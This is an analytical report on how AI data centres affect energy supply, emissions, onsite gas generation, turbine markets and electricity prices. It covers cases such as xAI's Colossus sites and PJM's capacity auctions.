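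The announcements also vary greatly in how firm their commitments are. Meta has nuclear agreements for more than 6 GW with the SMR developers Oklo and TerraPower and with Vistra, which runs existing plants. Deep Fission, another developer, has announced plans to supply 12.5 GW to data centres and other large users. Companies that have not yet built a commercial reactor will struggle to deliver so much capacity by the early 2030s, so the 45 GW is better read as a measure of interest than as a forecast.

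Geothermal plants generate electricity from underground heat and can also run around the clock. Conventional plants need natural reservoirs of hot water or steam. Next-generation designs create underground pathways for water in hot rock, so developers could build them in many more places.

Google agreed in 2026 to buy up to 150 MW of new geothermal power from Ormat Technologies. Meta has agreed to buy up to 150 MW of next-generation geothermal power from Sage Geosystems. If both projects supplied the full 150 MW 90% of the time, they would generate about 2.4 TWh a year, which is tiny compared with the growth in data centres' electricity use. In April 2026 the IEA expected the first commercial next-generation geothermal project, by Fervo Energy, to start supplying electricity in 2026 or 2027. Geothermal is therefore likely to supply electricity sooner than small modular reactors, but in much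 smaller amounts.

### Emissions

The IEA expects carbon dioxide emissions from data centres' electricity to double from today's level to around 350 million tonnes in 2035, about 2% of the power sector's total. Electricity use grows by a factor of about 2.5 over the same period, so emissions per kilowatt-hour fall by about a fifth.

The new projection is worse than the one from 2025, when the IEA expected emissions to peak at about 320 Mt around 2030 and decline to 300 Mt by 2035. Its projection of electricity use in 2035 has barely changed, so the difference comes mostly from a dirtier mix of power plants.

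The 2% share is small, but data centres were one of the few sectors whose emissions the IEA expected to rise by 2030, according to Macao News's coverage of the 2025 report. In one scenario, their emissions grew more than those of any other sector.

Emissions also depend on location, which the global figure does not show. Coal emits roughly twice as much carbon dioxide per kilowatt-hour as gas. Based on the regional shares above, a kilowatt-hour used by a data centre in China causes about 75% more emissions than one used in the United States. Moving a data centre to a cleaner grid can therefore cut the emissions attributed to it, but the effect on total emissions depends on which plants supply the additional power.

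Suppose a grid generates 40 TWh from nuclear plants, which are already running at full output, and 60 TWh from gas. New data centres then use another 10 TWh, all of which has to come from gas. An estimate based on the grid's new average mix would attribute only 6.4 TWh of that increase in gas power to the data centres and the other 3.6 TWh to other customers.

The IEA's 2025 scenarios show a similar effect. In the Lift-Off Case, data centres used about 305 TWh more in 2030 than in the Base Case, and their emissions were about 155 Mt higher:

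- average in the Base Case: 320 Mt ÷ 945 TWh = 0.34 kg per kWh
- additional use in the Lift-Off Case: 155 Mt ÷ 305 TWh = 0.51 kg per kWh

In those scenarios, the additional electricity was about 50% dirtier than average, because long waits for grid connections limited how quickly developers could add renewables. If data centres grow faster than the IEA expects, their emissions will probably grow even faster.

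### What share prices suggest about AI and energy

Spencer and Singh also tested whether investors treat energy companies as part of the AI boom. They compared daily share price movements from January 2018 to November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, with those from December 2022 to January 2026. They estimated whether shares in each part of the energy sector had begun to move more closely with AI shares, controlling for wider market movements and major changes in US energy policy.

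The link strengthened most for US nuclear companies and for makers of large gas turbines and grid equipment. The change was not statistically significant for most of the energy sector, including US utilities, even those in areas with many data centres. Still, the market value of utilities in these areas rose by 38% after ChatGPT's release, compared with 17% for other US utilities and more than 70% for the S&P 500, an index of large US companies.

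The IEA expects data centres to require $0.5 trillion to $1 trillion of energy investment by 2030, out of about $18 trillion for the whole energy sector. A gas turbine maker can gain a lot from that spending, but it would make little difference to a large oil company.

The study cannot prove that data centres caused the change. Turbine makers and nuclear companies have also benefited from rising general electricity demand, and investors' enthusiasm for both could move together for other reasons. The closer link is a risk especially for nuclear developers, because a fall in AI shares could make it harder for them to raise money just as their customers cut back.

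## Gas-fired power built at the data centre

A data centre takes one or two years to build, but in many places a grid connection takes much longer. Some developers therefore plan onsite generation, a power plant at the data centre that supplies it directly. Nearly all of these plants would burn natural gas, and most would be in the United States.

### Why developers build their own plants

AI companies will pay a lot to open a data centre sooner. *Bypassing the Grid*, Thomas's report for the data firm Cleanview, estimates that an AI data centre can earn $10 billion to $12 billion a year per gigawatt. *What is So Hard About Behind-The-Meter Power For Datacenters?* (Holbrook, Boswall and Eliahou Ontiveros, 2026) puts the revenue at up to $100 billion and the cost of a power plant for 1 GW of computing equipment at about $5 billion. Both publishers sell research on this market, and their revenue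 estimates differ almost tenfold. Even on the lower estimate, opening a year earlier brings in revenue of about twice the cost of the power plant.

Onsite plants take three main forms:

- A bridge runs until the grid connection arrives and then becomes backup. In Virginia, Vantage Data Centers has run a site on eight gas turbines since September 2025, because the local utility could not connect it for years.
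- A hybrid uses the plant and the grid together. A 1,000 MW data centre might have a 1,200 MW plant and permission to import 250 MW. If the whole plant failed, the site would have to cut its use by at least 750 MW or find other power.
- Full self-supply has no grid connection. OpenAI's campus in Shackelford County, Texas, will have 1.4 GW of computing equipment and more than 500 gas engines of 4.25 MW each, or over 2.1 GW in total.

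### The Memphis site

The largest data centre project to rely mainly on onsite power is in Memphis, Tennessee, and belongs to xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, which is now part of SpaceX. In 2024 and 2025, xAI installed more than 400 MW of gas turbines to power its first data centre there, Colossus 1, until it could connect to the grid. It scaled them back once a 150 MW grid connection opened, with 150 MW of batteries as backup. Swings in the data centre's load had damaged the turbines, according to *xAI Got Permits for 15 Turbines and Ran 35* (Owen, 2026), a summary of a CNBC film.

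Colossus 2, which opened in January 2026, uses far more gas. The data centre is in Memphis, but its power plant is across the state line in Southaven, Mississippi. Gaffney reports in *The data center backlash comes for SpaceXAI's Colossus* that by July, state regulators had counted 69 temporary turbines there, with a capacity of about 1,775 MW. Mississippi has also approved a permanent 1.2 GW plant with 41 turbines.

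On 29 November, Musk announced that Colossus 2 was connecting to the grid of the Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA), a federally owned utility, and would get almost 1 GW from it. Focal News' *Musk's Colossus 2 AI Data Center Now Drawing Power From TVA Grid* (2026) reports that TVA welcomed the company as a customer but has not confirmed that figure, and that the terms remain unpublished. The only TVA approval on record, from August, is for "more than 100 MW", according to Voltgrid News' *SpaceX Colossus 2* (2026). The site is moving to a mix of grid power and on-site gas, and its permanent turbines suggest that the company plans to keep burning gas.

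### Planned plants and actual construction

Spencer and Singh counted over 100 GW of planned gas capacity at data centres worldwide, only around 13 GW of it outside the United States. They checked satellite images of 63 planned plants totalling 50 GW.

| Stage | Share of capacity, February 2025 | Share of capacity, February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| No site work | nearly 90% | 75% |
| Site preparation | 1% | 10% |
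| Visible structures | 6% | 11% |
| Complete or nearly complete | 5% | about 5% |

Developers therefore started work on 6 to 7 GW of this capacity in a year but finished almost none.

Plans have grown quickly since then. In *U.S. gas power proposals tied to data centers nearly double*, Martos (2026) counted 189 GW of planned gas capacity for US data centres in mid-2026, including 16.9 GW under construction. Martos works for Global Energy Monitor, a nonprofit whose data the IEA also used. Thomas found projects totalling only about 90 GW at 59 sites, with 2 GW operating and 1.1 GW under construction.

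The gap in construction is too large for timing alone to explain. Cleanview checks satellite images for construction of the generating plant, so it probably leaves out projects where only other work has begun. Either way, developers are building less than a tenth of what they have planned.

Equipment orders suggest stronger commitment. Holbrook and colleagues track binding orders for 75 GW of onsite power equipment at AI data centres, including engines and fuel cells. More than half of the projects in Martos's count have no named equipment maker.

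Human Progress' *US data centers are driving a surge in gas fired power projects* cites an estimate by Thomas that about 30% of proposed US gas plants have historically reached operation. At that rate, about 57 GW of the 189 GW would eventually open. But the estimate is based mostly on ordinary power plants. For a plant built at a data centre, lenders usually also require the data centre to have a tenant before they will finance it. In June, Cleanview's *Data Center Developers Want to Build Their Own Power Plants* reported that work had stalled for months at Project Matador, once billed as the world's largest off-grid data centre, because its developer had no tenant.

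### Why a 1 GW site needs more than 1 GW of turbines

Data centres typically aim to have power at least 99.999% of the time, which allows about five minutes of interruption a year. A grid connection with batteries and backup generators can meet that target. A single gas turbine is available only 85 to 95% of the time because of breakdowns and maintenance. Spencer and Singh estimate that an onsite plant therefore needs 30 to 70% more capacity than the data centre's demand.

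Suppose a 1 GW site needs ten 100 MW turbines, and each is available 95% of the time. If it has only ten, they are all available for 0.95¹⁰, or 60%, of the year. With more turbines, some can fail without leaving the site short of power. If failures are independent, the chance that exactly *k* of *n* turbines are out is:

(number of ways to choose *k* from *n*) × 0.05^*k* × 0.95^(*n* − *k*)

A site with thirteen turbines is short of power when four or more are out of service. The probability of this is 0.31%, or 27 hours a year.

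| Turbines installed | Site is short when | Time short each year |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 or more are out | 3,515 hours |
| 13 | 4 or more are out | 27 hours |
| 15 | 6 or more are out | about half an hour |
| 16 | 7 or more are out | about 3 minutes |

Sixteen turbines, or 60% extra capacity, would meet the 99.999% target. If each turbine were available only 85% of the time, the site would need twenty to match the reliability that fifteen provide at 95%.

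Smaller generators need less reserve capacity because each failure removes less power, but they cost more per kilowatt. Spencer and Singh assume $2,500 per kilowatt for a 50 MW turbine and $1,450 for a 300 MW one.

Turbines that share a gas pipeline do not fail independently, because an outage on the pipeline stops them all. If the pipeline is out for nine hours a year, the site with fifteen turbines is short of power for about nine and a half hours, instead of the half hour expected if failures were independent. More turbines would not help. The owner needs a second pipeline, stored fuel that the turbines can also burn, or separate diesel generators. A design fault shared by identical turbines could cause a similar problem.

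However, the calculation overstates the effect of maintenance because it treats planned work as random. An operator can service one turbine at a time and schedule the work for periods of low demand.

### Cost, and why Europe builds almost none

Spencer and Singh estimate that onsite gas power in the United States costs $180 to $220 per megawatt-hour when turbines are available 85% of the time. Large industrial customers pay as little as $60 per megawatt-hour for grid power in some states, including Texas and Louisiana. Even at 95% availability, onsite power costs more than grid power in much of the country.

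The estimate seems to be based on a quick payback. Twenty turbines at $2,000 per kilowatt cost $4 billion. With the IEA's 7% cost of capital and 70% load factor, the total cost including fuel is about $200 per megawatt-hour if the owner recovers the investment in five years, but only about $100 over twenty years. The higher figure is reasonable for a temporary plant that a developer needs for a few years, but probably too high for a permanent one.

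High electricity prices do not necessarily deter developers. A 1 GW data centre with a 70% load factor would pay about $860 million more a year for electricity at $200 per megawatt-hour than at $60. That is less than a tenth of the revenue Cleanview estimates. The extra cost matters more once a grid connection is available, because the owner can then get cheaper power without delaying the opening.

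Gas is the main reason the calculation works less well in Europe. A turbine that turns 40% of the fuel's energy into electricity needs about 8.5 million British thermal units (MBtu) of gas per megawatt-hour. At the $4 per MBtu that the IEA assumes for the United States and Europe's 2025 average of around $12, the fuel alone costs:

- United States: 8.5 × $4 = $34 per MWh
- Europe: 8.5 × $12 = $102 per MWh

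Onsite power in Europe that is as reliable as the local grid costs $190 to $300 per megawatt-hour, including equipment. Industrial customers in the European Union pay about $150 on average for grid power. European developers also face long waits to connect to the grid, so a few might still pay more for onsite power, but they have much less reason to do so than developers in Texas.

### The gas turbine shortage

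Developers who decide to build a plant may have to wait for turbines. According to the IEA, orders rose by 70% in 2025 to their highest level in 25 years. Buyers in the United States ordered about 54 GW, just over 40% of the total, which implies roughly 130 GW worldwide. The leading makers can produce only 50 to 60 GW a year. Some buyers now wait five years or more, and companies afraid of missing out have ordered early, which lengthens the queue.

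Data centres were not the main cause of orders worldwide. Spencer and Singh could link only about 10% of the US orders directly to data centres. Another 24 GW went to states with many data centres or fast growth in their electricity use. Even if data centres caused all of those orders, they would account for less than a quarter of the world total. Outside the United States, most buyers were responding to other kinds of electricity demand.

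S&P Global's *Data center loads drive gas turbine orders to highest level since 2000* (2026) attributes the surge in orders to US data centres. This only partly contradicts the IEA, because S&P Global's total of 51 GW is close to the IEA's figure for the United States and probably leaves out most foreign orders.

Data centres' role has grown since. Holbrook and colleagues report about 20 GW of binding orders for onsite power at AI data centres in the second quarter of 2026. That is almost four times the turbine capacity that the IEA linked directly to data centres in all of 2025, although the 20 GW also includes equipment other than turbines. Carbon Brief's *AI boom means US is now 'investing more' in fossil-fuel power* cites IEA data showing that plants dedicated to US data centres have attracted more investment in new gas turbines since the start of 2025 than any country outside the United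 States.

Turbine makers are expanding production, but the earliest available delivery dates for many turbines are now after 2030. Developers are therefore turning to reciprocating engines, which use pistons and are quicker to make and install. Planned engine capacity for US data centres more than tripled in the first half of 2026, to 45 GW. Caterpillar is raising its output of large engines to nearly three times the 2024 level, and the engine maker INNIO plans to expand from 3.5 GW a year in 2025 to around 10 GW by 2030. Engines could shorten the wait considerably, but plants still need transformers and switchgear, which are also scarce.

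Some turbine buyers have no data centre site and hope to resell their place in the queue. In one sale, the buyer paid 16% above the original price for an earlier delivery slot, or 46% more once all costs were included. As with grid connections, part of the turbine shortage comes from speculation and could ease quickly if projects fail.

### Pollution and permits

Burning gas produces nitrogen oxides, which contribute to smog. In most of the United States, a simple gas turbine plant that could emit more than 250 tons of a pollutant a year needs a full federal review, with air-quality modelling and public comment. At an emission rate of 0.10 grams of nitrogen oxides per kilowatt-hour, a plant reaches that limit at about 259 MW if it runs all year. A gigawatt-scale plant would need much cleaner equipment to stay below the limit.

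Developers of Oracle's Project Jupiter in New Mexico tried to avoid the review by splitting their turbines into two plants. One plant could have emitted 521 tons of nitrogen oxides a year, but the developers proposed limiting it to 248.9 tons. State regulators decided they could not enforce a limit so close to the threshold for review. After about 7,155 public comments, the developers withdrew the applications in April 2026 and switched to fuel cells, which produce electricity without a flame and would cut nitrogen oxide emissions by around 92%. The fuel cells still use gas and emit carbon dioxide.

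The change did not keep the project on schedule. The state's supreme court suspended the permit process in August, and the pipeline company has moved its start date from August 2026 to February 2027. Holbrook and colleagues expect the first gas in April or May and full power only in mid-2028. By generating power onsite, the project avoids waiting for the grid but has to wait for a permit and a pipeline instead.

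In Mississippi, xAI installed its turbines before getting air permits. The state's regulator had told the company it did not need permits because the turbines sat on trailers and would stay for less than a year. The NAACP, a civil rights organisation, sued in April 2026, alleging that at least 27 turbines could emit about 1,700 tons of nitrogen oxides a year, nearly seven times the federal threshold. Tom's Hardware's *SpaceX loses bid to dismiss lawsuit over xAI data center pollution* reports a later allegation of over 5,000 tons, plus 47 tons of formaldehyde, which causes cancer.

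The US Justice Department tried to stop the case, arguing that shutting down the power plant would threaten AI innovation and national security. The court refused its request on 19 October, and the department then filed a claim against the NAACP (Moltzen, 2026, *Trump administration sues NAACP to kill pollution case against xAI*). On 30 October the judge also refused xAI's request to dismiss the case, finding that the turbines were not exempt as mobile sources (Stan, 2026, *xAI loses bid to dismiss NAACP lawsuit over Mississippi gas turbines*). The court has not yet decided on penalties, but the ruling makes it riskier for other developers to start with turbines on trailers and apply for permits later.

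Neighbours also object to the noise. Gaffney describes a constant drone in homes near the Southaven plant, despite a $7 million sound wall. Eggers (2026), in *Noise pollution from data centers is coming*, reports that developers plan dozens of similar projects in other states.

Onsite plants often waste more fuel than large grid plants, most of which reuse the turbine's exhaust heat to generate more electricity. Simple turbines and engines make up nearly half of the gas capacity planned for data centres, compared with 17% of other gas projects. At 40% efficiency, an onsite plant emits about 0.45 kg of carbon dioxide per kilowatt-hour. That is a third more than the 0.34 kg average the IEA projected in 2025 for data centres' electricity in 2030.

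### How much could be running by 2030

Spencer and Singh project 15 to 27 GW of onsite gas capacity worldwide in 2030. Because some turbines would be held in reserve, this capacity would serve 9 to 20 GW of data centre demand. In the United States, onsite projects would cover 6 to 13% of the growth in data centre capacity.

The investment bank Goldman Sachs gave a much higher estimate in November 2025, saying that onsite plants could meet a quarter to a third of the growth in data centres' electricity demand through 2030, according to CoStar's *Batteries, on-site power plants may accelerate launch of new data centers* (2026).

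The low end of the IEA's range, 15 GW by the end of 2030, now looks easy to reach. Cleanview expects about 3 GW to be running in the United States by the end of 2026, and between 5 and 13 GW a year later, depending on delays. Growing from 3 GW to 15 GW would take only 3 GW of new capacity a year from the end of 2026. If just over a third of the 75 GW of binding orders were running by the end of 2030, capacity would exceed the high end of the range, 27 GW. The need for permits, pipelines and skilled labour makes that difficult, but the upper half of the range is more likely than the lower half.

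## Whether data centres raise electricity prices

Most data centres share power plants and lines with households and other businesses, so their demand can change everyone's bills. It can raise prices because the system has to run costlier plants and build new equipment, or lower them because the cost of existing equipment is spread over more sales. In the United States, the effect on average household prices up to 2024 was fairly small, and researchers disagree about whether data centres raised or lowered them. In the mid-Atlantic states, data centres have since added billions of dollars to the cost of securing enough power plants.

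### How new demand moves prices

In a competitive wholesale market, the grid operator calls on the cheapest power plants first, and the last plant it needs sets the price for all of them. Suppose a region uses 10,000 MWh in an hour and the last plant charges $40 per megawatt-hour. A new data centre uses another 1,000 MWh, which brings in a plant that charges $45:

- paid by the data centre: 1,000 × $45 = $45,000
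- extra paid by everyone else: 10,000 × $5 = $50,000

The $50,000 goes to plants that would have run anyway and is just over half of the extra money that power plants receive. *Processing Power* (Kay, Reaser and Taylor, 2026), a Federal Reserve Bank of Dallas working paper, puts that share at roughly half for US data centres.

Congestion makes the effect larger near clusters of data centres. When the power lines into an area are full, the grid operator has to run expensive plants nearby even if cheaper ones elsewhere are idle. Over several years, utilities also build new plants and lines, and add the cost to bills. This new supply tends to arrive late. *Data Center Agglomeration and Power Infrastructure Capacity in the United States* (2026), which tracks US counties from 2010 to 2024, identifies a "grid construction lag" three years after the first data centres open.

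The opposite effect comes from fixed costs. According to Spencer and Singh, paying back the investment in power plants and networks usually makes up 40 to 60% of a power system's total cost, and this amount hardly changes when customers use more electricity. Rivera Rivota, Weigelt and Guevara (2026), in *The Effects of Load Growth on Electricity Prices in the United States*, describe how US regulators turn such costs into rates. In simplified form:

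average rate = (value of assets × allowed return + operating costs) ÷ electricity sold

If a utility sells more electricity without adding many assets, the average rate falls. Rates can also fall when a utility has to build, if the new equipment costs less per megawatt-hour than the old.

### Why the size of the connection matters

Engineers design power systems for the hours of highest demand. Suppose that plants and lines cost $250 a year for each kilowatt of capacity, and that average demand is 60% of the peak. This 60% is the system's load factor. The fixed cost of each megawatt-hour is then:

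$250 ÷ (8,760 hours × 60%) = $0.048 per kWh, or $48 per MWh

A utility now adds capacity at the same price for a data centre, and reserves as much as the owner has contracted for. The result depends on how much of it the data centre uses:

- 85% of contracted capacity: $34 per MWh
- 30% of contracted capacity: $95 per MWh

If the system has a 10 GW peak and the data centre contracts for 1 GW, the first case lowers the average fixed cost by about $1.70 per MWh and the second raises it by about $2.30. Assuming all customers pay the same charge per MWh, a household that uses 10 MWh a year would pay about $17 less per year in the first case and about $23 more in the second.

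The break-even point is the system's own load factor, 60%, as long as new capacity costs the same as old. If new capacity costs more, the break-even point rises in proportion:

60% × ($350 ÷ $250) = 84%

If new capacity costs more than about $417 per kilowatt, even a data centre that ran at full power all year would raise the average electricity price. Long waits for transformers and turbines suggest that new capacity is now expensive in many places. But where a system has spare capacity, the utility may need to build very little, and almost any new customer lowers the average.

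Data centres can use much less power than they contract for, because owners install servers gradually and often contract for more than they need. Their load factors, meaning average use divided by their own peak, are still typically 75 to 90%, so they look like ideal customers by that measure. For example, a site with a 100 MW contract might draw 30 MW on average and never more than 35 MW. Its load factor is 86%, but its capacity utilisation, the share of contracted capacity it uses, is 30%.

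Other customers are therefore most at risk of higher prices in a data centre's first years, before it fills up. A site that agrees to cut its electricity use at peak times reduces this risk because it needs less capacity.

### What happened to prices

Spencer and Singh compared changes in electricity demand with changes in inflation-adjusted retail prices from 2019 to 2024, across US states, EU countries, Japan, Korea and Singapore. They found only a weak relationship. In the EU, prices often rose while demand was flat or falling. US states where demand grew faster generally did not have larger price increases, which agrees with a 2025 study by Wiser and colleagues.

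The comparison shows that growing demand does not always make electricity more expensive, but it provides little evidence about data centres in particular. The IEA did not control for fuel prices, taxes, subsidies or the 2022 energy crisis, and averages for a whole state or country can hide increases near a cluster of data centres. Prices may also affect demand, since high prices lead people to use less electricity and companies to build elsewhere.

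The comparison also stops just before US prices began rising faster than inflation. Prices roughly tracked inflation from 2019 to 2024, but in 2025 the average household price rose more than twice as fast as inflation, according to Rivera Rivota and colleagues. An update to the study by Wiser and colleagues, reported by Utility Dive (2026), found that average US rates for all customers rose by 2.6% in 2025 after inflation. They are now 3% higher than in 2019 in real terms, so nearly all of the increase came in 2025.

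Data centres were one of several causes of rising electricity prices. Utilities are also replacing old equipment and strengthening their networks against storms, and gas prices have been volatile. In California, wildfire costs account for about 17% of what utilities collect, or roughly 4 cents per kilowatt-hour. Investor-owned utilities asked regulators for a record $18.2 billion in rate increases in 2025, up from $8.2 billion in 2019.

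### Studies that try to isolate data centres

Economists have used several methods to estimate what prices would have been without data centres. In *Have Data Centers Raised Your Electric Bill?*, Watten, Bistline and Blanford (2026) found that data centres lowered prices. They estimate that 10% more data centre capacity in a state reduced household prices by about 0.4%, and that data centre growth between 2019 and 2024 reduced the average household's price by 6%. Two of the three authors work for EPRI, a research institute that power companies fund.

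Developers may choose states where they expect cheap power, which would make data centres appear to lower prices even if they had no effect. To avoid this, Watten and colleagues used the length of highway that a 1947 federal plan gave each state. Their method assumes that highway length influences where data centres go but is not related to electricity prices in any other way. The link between highways and data centres is fairly weak, with a test statistic of 7.8, whereas economists usually want at least 10. A further test that allows for weak links still rules out a price increase. A larger concern is that highway length may be related to prices in other ways, because states with long highways may also have more scattered populations and therefore different network costs.

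By contrast, a Massachusetts Institute of Technology study of utilities from 2010 to 2024 estimated that the arrival of data centres raised household electricity prices by 2.1%, according to EconoTimes' *MIT Paper Estimates Data Centers Raised U.S. Residential Power Rates 2.1%* (2026). The estimated increase was 5.6% at investor-owned utilities and smaller at publicly owned ones, while customer-owned cooperatives showed no increase. Effects were also larger in states that have opened power generation to competition, as expected from the wholesale mechanism.

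Vishrut Rana, Christian Kaps and Serguei Netessine studied 385 data centres and 42 utilities between 2020 and 2025. They estimated that data centres raised household prices by $1.70 per megawatt-hour and industrial prices by $5.40, about 4% and 15% of the respective total increases over the period (Nordqvist, 2026, *Data centers had different effects on industrial and household power prices*). Netessine held a part-time role at Amazon until April 2026, though none of the companies discussed funded the research.

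At the July 2026 average price of 18.31 cents per kWh, a household that uses 1,000 kWh a month would pay about $12 less a month under the Watten estimate, about $3.80 more under the MIT estimate, and $1.70 more under the estimate by Rana and colleagues.

Rana and colleagues also found no discernible increase from data centres associated with the major technology companies. The increases came from colocation centres, where the technology companies are among the largest tenants, so those companies may still have contributed. Microsoft's own sites, for example, account for less than half of its electricity use.

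Any effect is hard to detect in local studies. The New Jersey State Policy Lab (2026) at Rutgers University compared electricity bills with data centre locations. Regulators set rates for whole utilities, and at that level one estimate was an increase of $0.35 a month and another was a decrease of $2.00. Neither was statistically different from zero. New Jersey has few utilities, so the study could have missed a modest effect.

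Wholesale prices show a clearer increase. In *Processing Power*, Kay, Reaser and Taylor simulated US power plants hour by hour, with and without data centres, and found that data centres had raised wholesale prices by 6.9% nationally by 2025 and by 15% in northern Virginia. An earlier version of the paper put the national increase at 3 to 5%. In their preferred scenario, the national increase reaches 12.3% by 2028.

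This result is compatible with small changes in retail prices. If wholesale energy makes up 40% of a bill, a 6.9% increase in the wholesale price raises the bill by 2.8%, and spreading the network's fixed costs over more sales could offset some or all of that. The simulation captures the wholesale price effect well but does not by itself measure the effect of spreading fixed costs.

The studies of retail prices are also limited because most of their data come from years when data centres used less than 5% of US electricity and many systems had spare capacity. Watten and colleagues warn that supply constraints could reverse their result. Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory now projects that data centres will use 11.8% of US electricity in 2030, so estimates from the past decade are a weak guide to the next few years.

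### What Texas prices suggest

Buyers and sellers in Texas already trade electricity for delivery up to 2030. As of 5 March 2026, forward prices for the northern part of the state's grid varied widely by season but were otherwise fairly flat through 2030. Traders apparently expected new supply to keep up with demand, even though the US Energy Information Administration thought Texas demand could grow by as much as 14% in 2026 alone.

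Texas has quickly added solar farms, wind farms and batteries, and traders know that developers will not build most of the projects in its connection queue. Gas prices also strongly influence the forward price. If traders expected cheaper gas, that could hide some upward pressure from data centres.

Forward prices are useful because traders risk money on them, but few trades take place for the later years, and the prices include a premium for risk. They also cover only wholesale energy, so Texas households could face higher bills for new transmission lines even if traders are right about wholesale prices.

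### PJM's capacity auctions

PJM Interconnection runs the grid and the wholesale market for 67 million people in 13 states and Washington, DC. Its territory includes the Northern Virginia cluster. PJM also runs a capacity market, which pays power plants to be available in the future. These payments are separate from what the plants earn by selling energy. PJM normally buys capacity three years ahead, based on a forecast of peak demand.

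The table shows the results from PJM's *2028/2029 Base Residual Auction Report* (2026) for the past five delivery years, which start in June.

| Delivery year | Price, $ per MW per day | Price × capacity bought, $ billion |
|---|---|---|
| 2024/25 | 28.92 | 2.2 |
| 2025/26 | 269.92 | 14.7 |
| 2026/27 | 329.17 (at the cap) | 16.1 |
| 2027/28 | 333.44 (at the cap) | 16.4 |
| 2028/29 | 325.00 (at the cap) | 16.4 |

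If a household draws 3 kW when the whole system is at its peak, its share of the capacity cost would be $32 a year at the 2024/25 price and $356 at the 2028/29 price, an increase of $27 a month. Many customers will pay less because their utilities own power plants or have long-term contracts that protect them from auction prices.

The first of the high prices took effect in June 2025, so the IEA's comparison and the studies that end in 2024 include none of the jump.

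PJM's independent market monitor, Monitoring Analytics, calculates how much less the auctions would have cost without data centres. Its president, Joseph Bowring, told Utility Dive that data centres accounted for $6.3 billion, or 38%, of the cost of the July 2026 auction. Over the last four auctions, they accounted for $29.4 billion, or 46%. In the December 2025 auction, sites not yet built accounted for $6.2 billion of the $6.5 billion that the monitor attributed to data centres, Utility Dive reported.

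These figures do not measure what data centres cost other people, because data centres that open will pay part of the total. Even without data centres, the July auction would have cost about $10 billion, more than four times as much as the 2024/25 auction, so a large increase remains unexplained.

Several other changes tightened the market. PJM credited some gas plants with less capacity and raised its target reserve from 17.7% to 20% above peak demand, while new plants have waited years for grid connections. Monitoring Analytics criticised PJM for introducing a new market design before testing it fully, and found that small changes in the model's assumptions could move prices too much. PJM's *2027/2028 BRA Reserve Target Shortfall Report* attributes the shortfall to both the surge in data centre demand and problems in global supply chains.

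Data centres are nevertheless the main reason demand is growing. For the December 2025 auction, PJM (2025) raised its forecast of peak demand by 5,250 MW and attributed nearly 5,100 MW of that to data centres. The forecast may include projects that developers have proposed in several places at once. PJM has already lowered its forecast for 2026 but raised its long-term forecasts.

PJM's customers start paying for expected demand whether or not it arrives, so if the forecast is too high, they pay for capacity they do not need. This weakens an argument in NCEA's *Don't Blame the Data Centers* that data centres still in planning cannot have caused past price increases. Those data centres were not yet using power, but forecasts of their demand could still have raised prices.

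High prices should encourage companies to build power plants, but they have had little success so far. The July auction fell 6.8 GW short of PJM's reliability target and attracted only 525 MW of new or upgraded capacity. At the auction price, that capacity will earn about $62 million:

525 MW × $325 × 365 days = $62 million

Nearly all of the other $16.4 billion will go to existing plants and to customers who agree to cut their use when supply is tight. PJM held the auction only 23 months ahead, which leaves little time to build a power plant. *An Investigation of PJM's Capacity Market*, which New Jersey published in August 2026, adds that investors are wary because data centre demand is uncertain and PJM keeps considering reforms.

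According to *An Investigation of PJM's Capacity Market*, price caps protected customers from even higher prices in the last three auctions. But PJM warns that a cap can also reduce investment, which may lead to higher prices or less reliable power later.

### Who pays for the grid

Utilities recover most network costs through regular charges, partly per kilowatt-hour and partly per kilowatt of capacity. New customers usually also pay a connection charge. A shallow charge covers only the direct link to the grid, while a deep charge also covers reinforcements further away that the new customer makes necessary. If a site needs a $20 million link and $180 million of reinforcements, its owner pays $20 million under a shallow charge, and the utility adds the other $180 million to the costs that all its customers share. Under a deep charge, the owner pays the full $200 million.

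In PJM and California, data centres pay for their direct link to the grid and for applicable upgrades. Ireland and Singapore charge only for the link but restrict new connections. Ireland requires large new sites to have generating capacity, and Singapore allocates data centre capacity in rounds.

Unlike a deep charge, a minimum bill limits the cost to other customers if the utility builds a power plant for a site that then uses little electricity. In the earlier example, a data centre that uses 30% of its contracted capacity and pays the average $48 per megawatt-hour contributes $125 a year per kilowatt towards equipment that costs $250. If it had to pay for at least 80% of its contracted capacity, it would contribute $200. For a 1 GW site, the amount left for other customers to pay would fall from $125 million to $50 million a year. Exit fees and long contracts limit the cost to other customers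 if the owner closes the site early.

Virginia will apply these tools from January 2027. Its regulators approved a separate class for customers with loads above 25 MW and load factors above 75%, with minimum demand charges, exit fees and long-term commitments. Load factor is measured against the customer's own peak, so a half-empty data centre can still qualify. The new class is probably the strongest measure Spencer and Singh describe, but it does not protect Virginians from higher wholesale and capacity prices.

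Hydro-Québec, the utility that supplies most of Quebec, has proposed charging data centres above 5 MW about twice what large customers pay now. A higher price can cover the extra cost of new supply and discourage projects that are not worth that cost. Whether the higher price protects households depends on how much new supply costs and how the utility uses the extra revenue.

The table compares how far these measures protect other customers.

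| Measure | Protects them from | Leaves them exposed to |
|---|---|---|
| Deep connection charge | Grid reinforcements for the new site | The cost of new power plants, and higher market prices |
| Minimum bill | Equipment that the site reserves but does not use | Higher market prices |
| Exit fee or long contract | Unpaid costs if the site closes early | Costs that remain after the contract ends |
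| Higher rate for data centres | The gap between old and new supply costs | Mistakes in estimating those costs |
| Voluntary pledge | Costs that a company chooses to cover | All other costs |

Onsite power and direct contracts can also shift costs to other customers. If a data centre takes the output of an existing power plant next door, other customers lose that supply. If it generates its own power but keeps a grid connection as backup, it may pay less towards the grid while still relying on it.

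### Pledges and rules since spring 2026

On 4 March 2026, seven technology companies, including Google, Meta and Microsoft, signed a pledge at the White House to protect other electricity customers from price increases. They could do this by paying for grid upgrades or securing additional power plants. The pledge is not binding. More than 300 organisations had joined by October, according to the White House. They account for about 80% of the electricity supplied to US homes and businesses, so they must include many utilities.

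Some companies have made more specific promises. Microsoft plans to seek rates that cover both the electricity its data centres use and the related infrastructure. Anthropic says it will cover consumer price increases tied to its data centres and pay for the grid upgrades needed to connect them. None of the announcements includes before-and-after figures for household bills.

Bowring argues that companies cannot keep the pledge under PJM's current rules. Everyone in PJM buys capacity in the same auction, so a data centre that pays its own bill still raises the price for other customers. The monitor wants data centres to contract for their own power plants. For those that cannot, PJM would hold a separate auction with 15-year contracts. This is the only proposal here that deals directly with the shared price, but it would work only if developers could build enough new plants.

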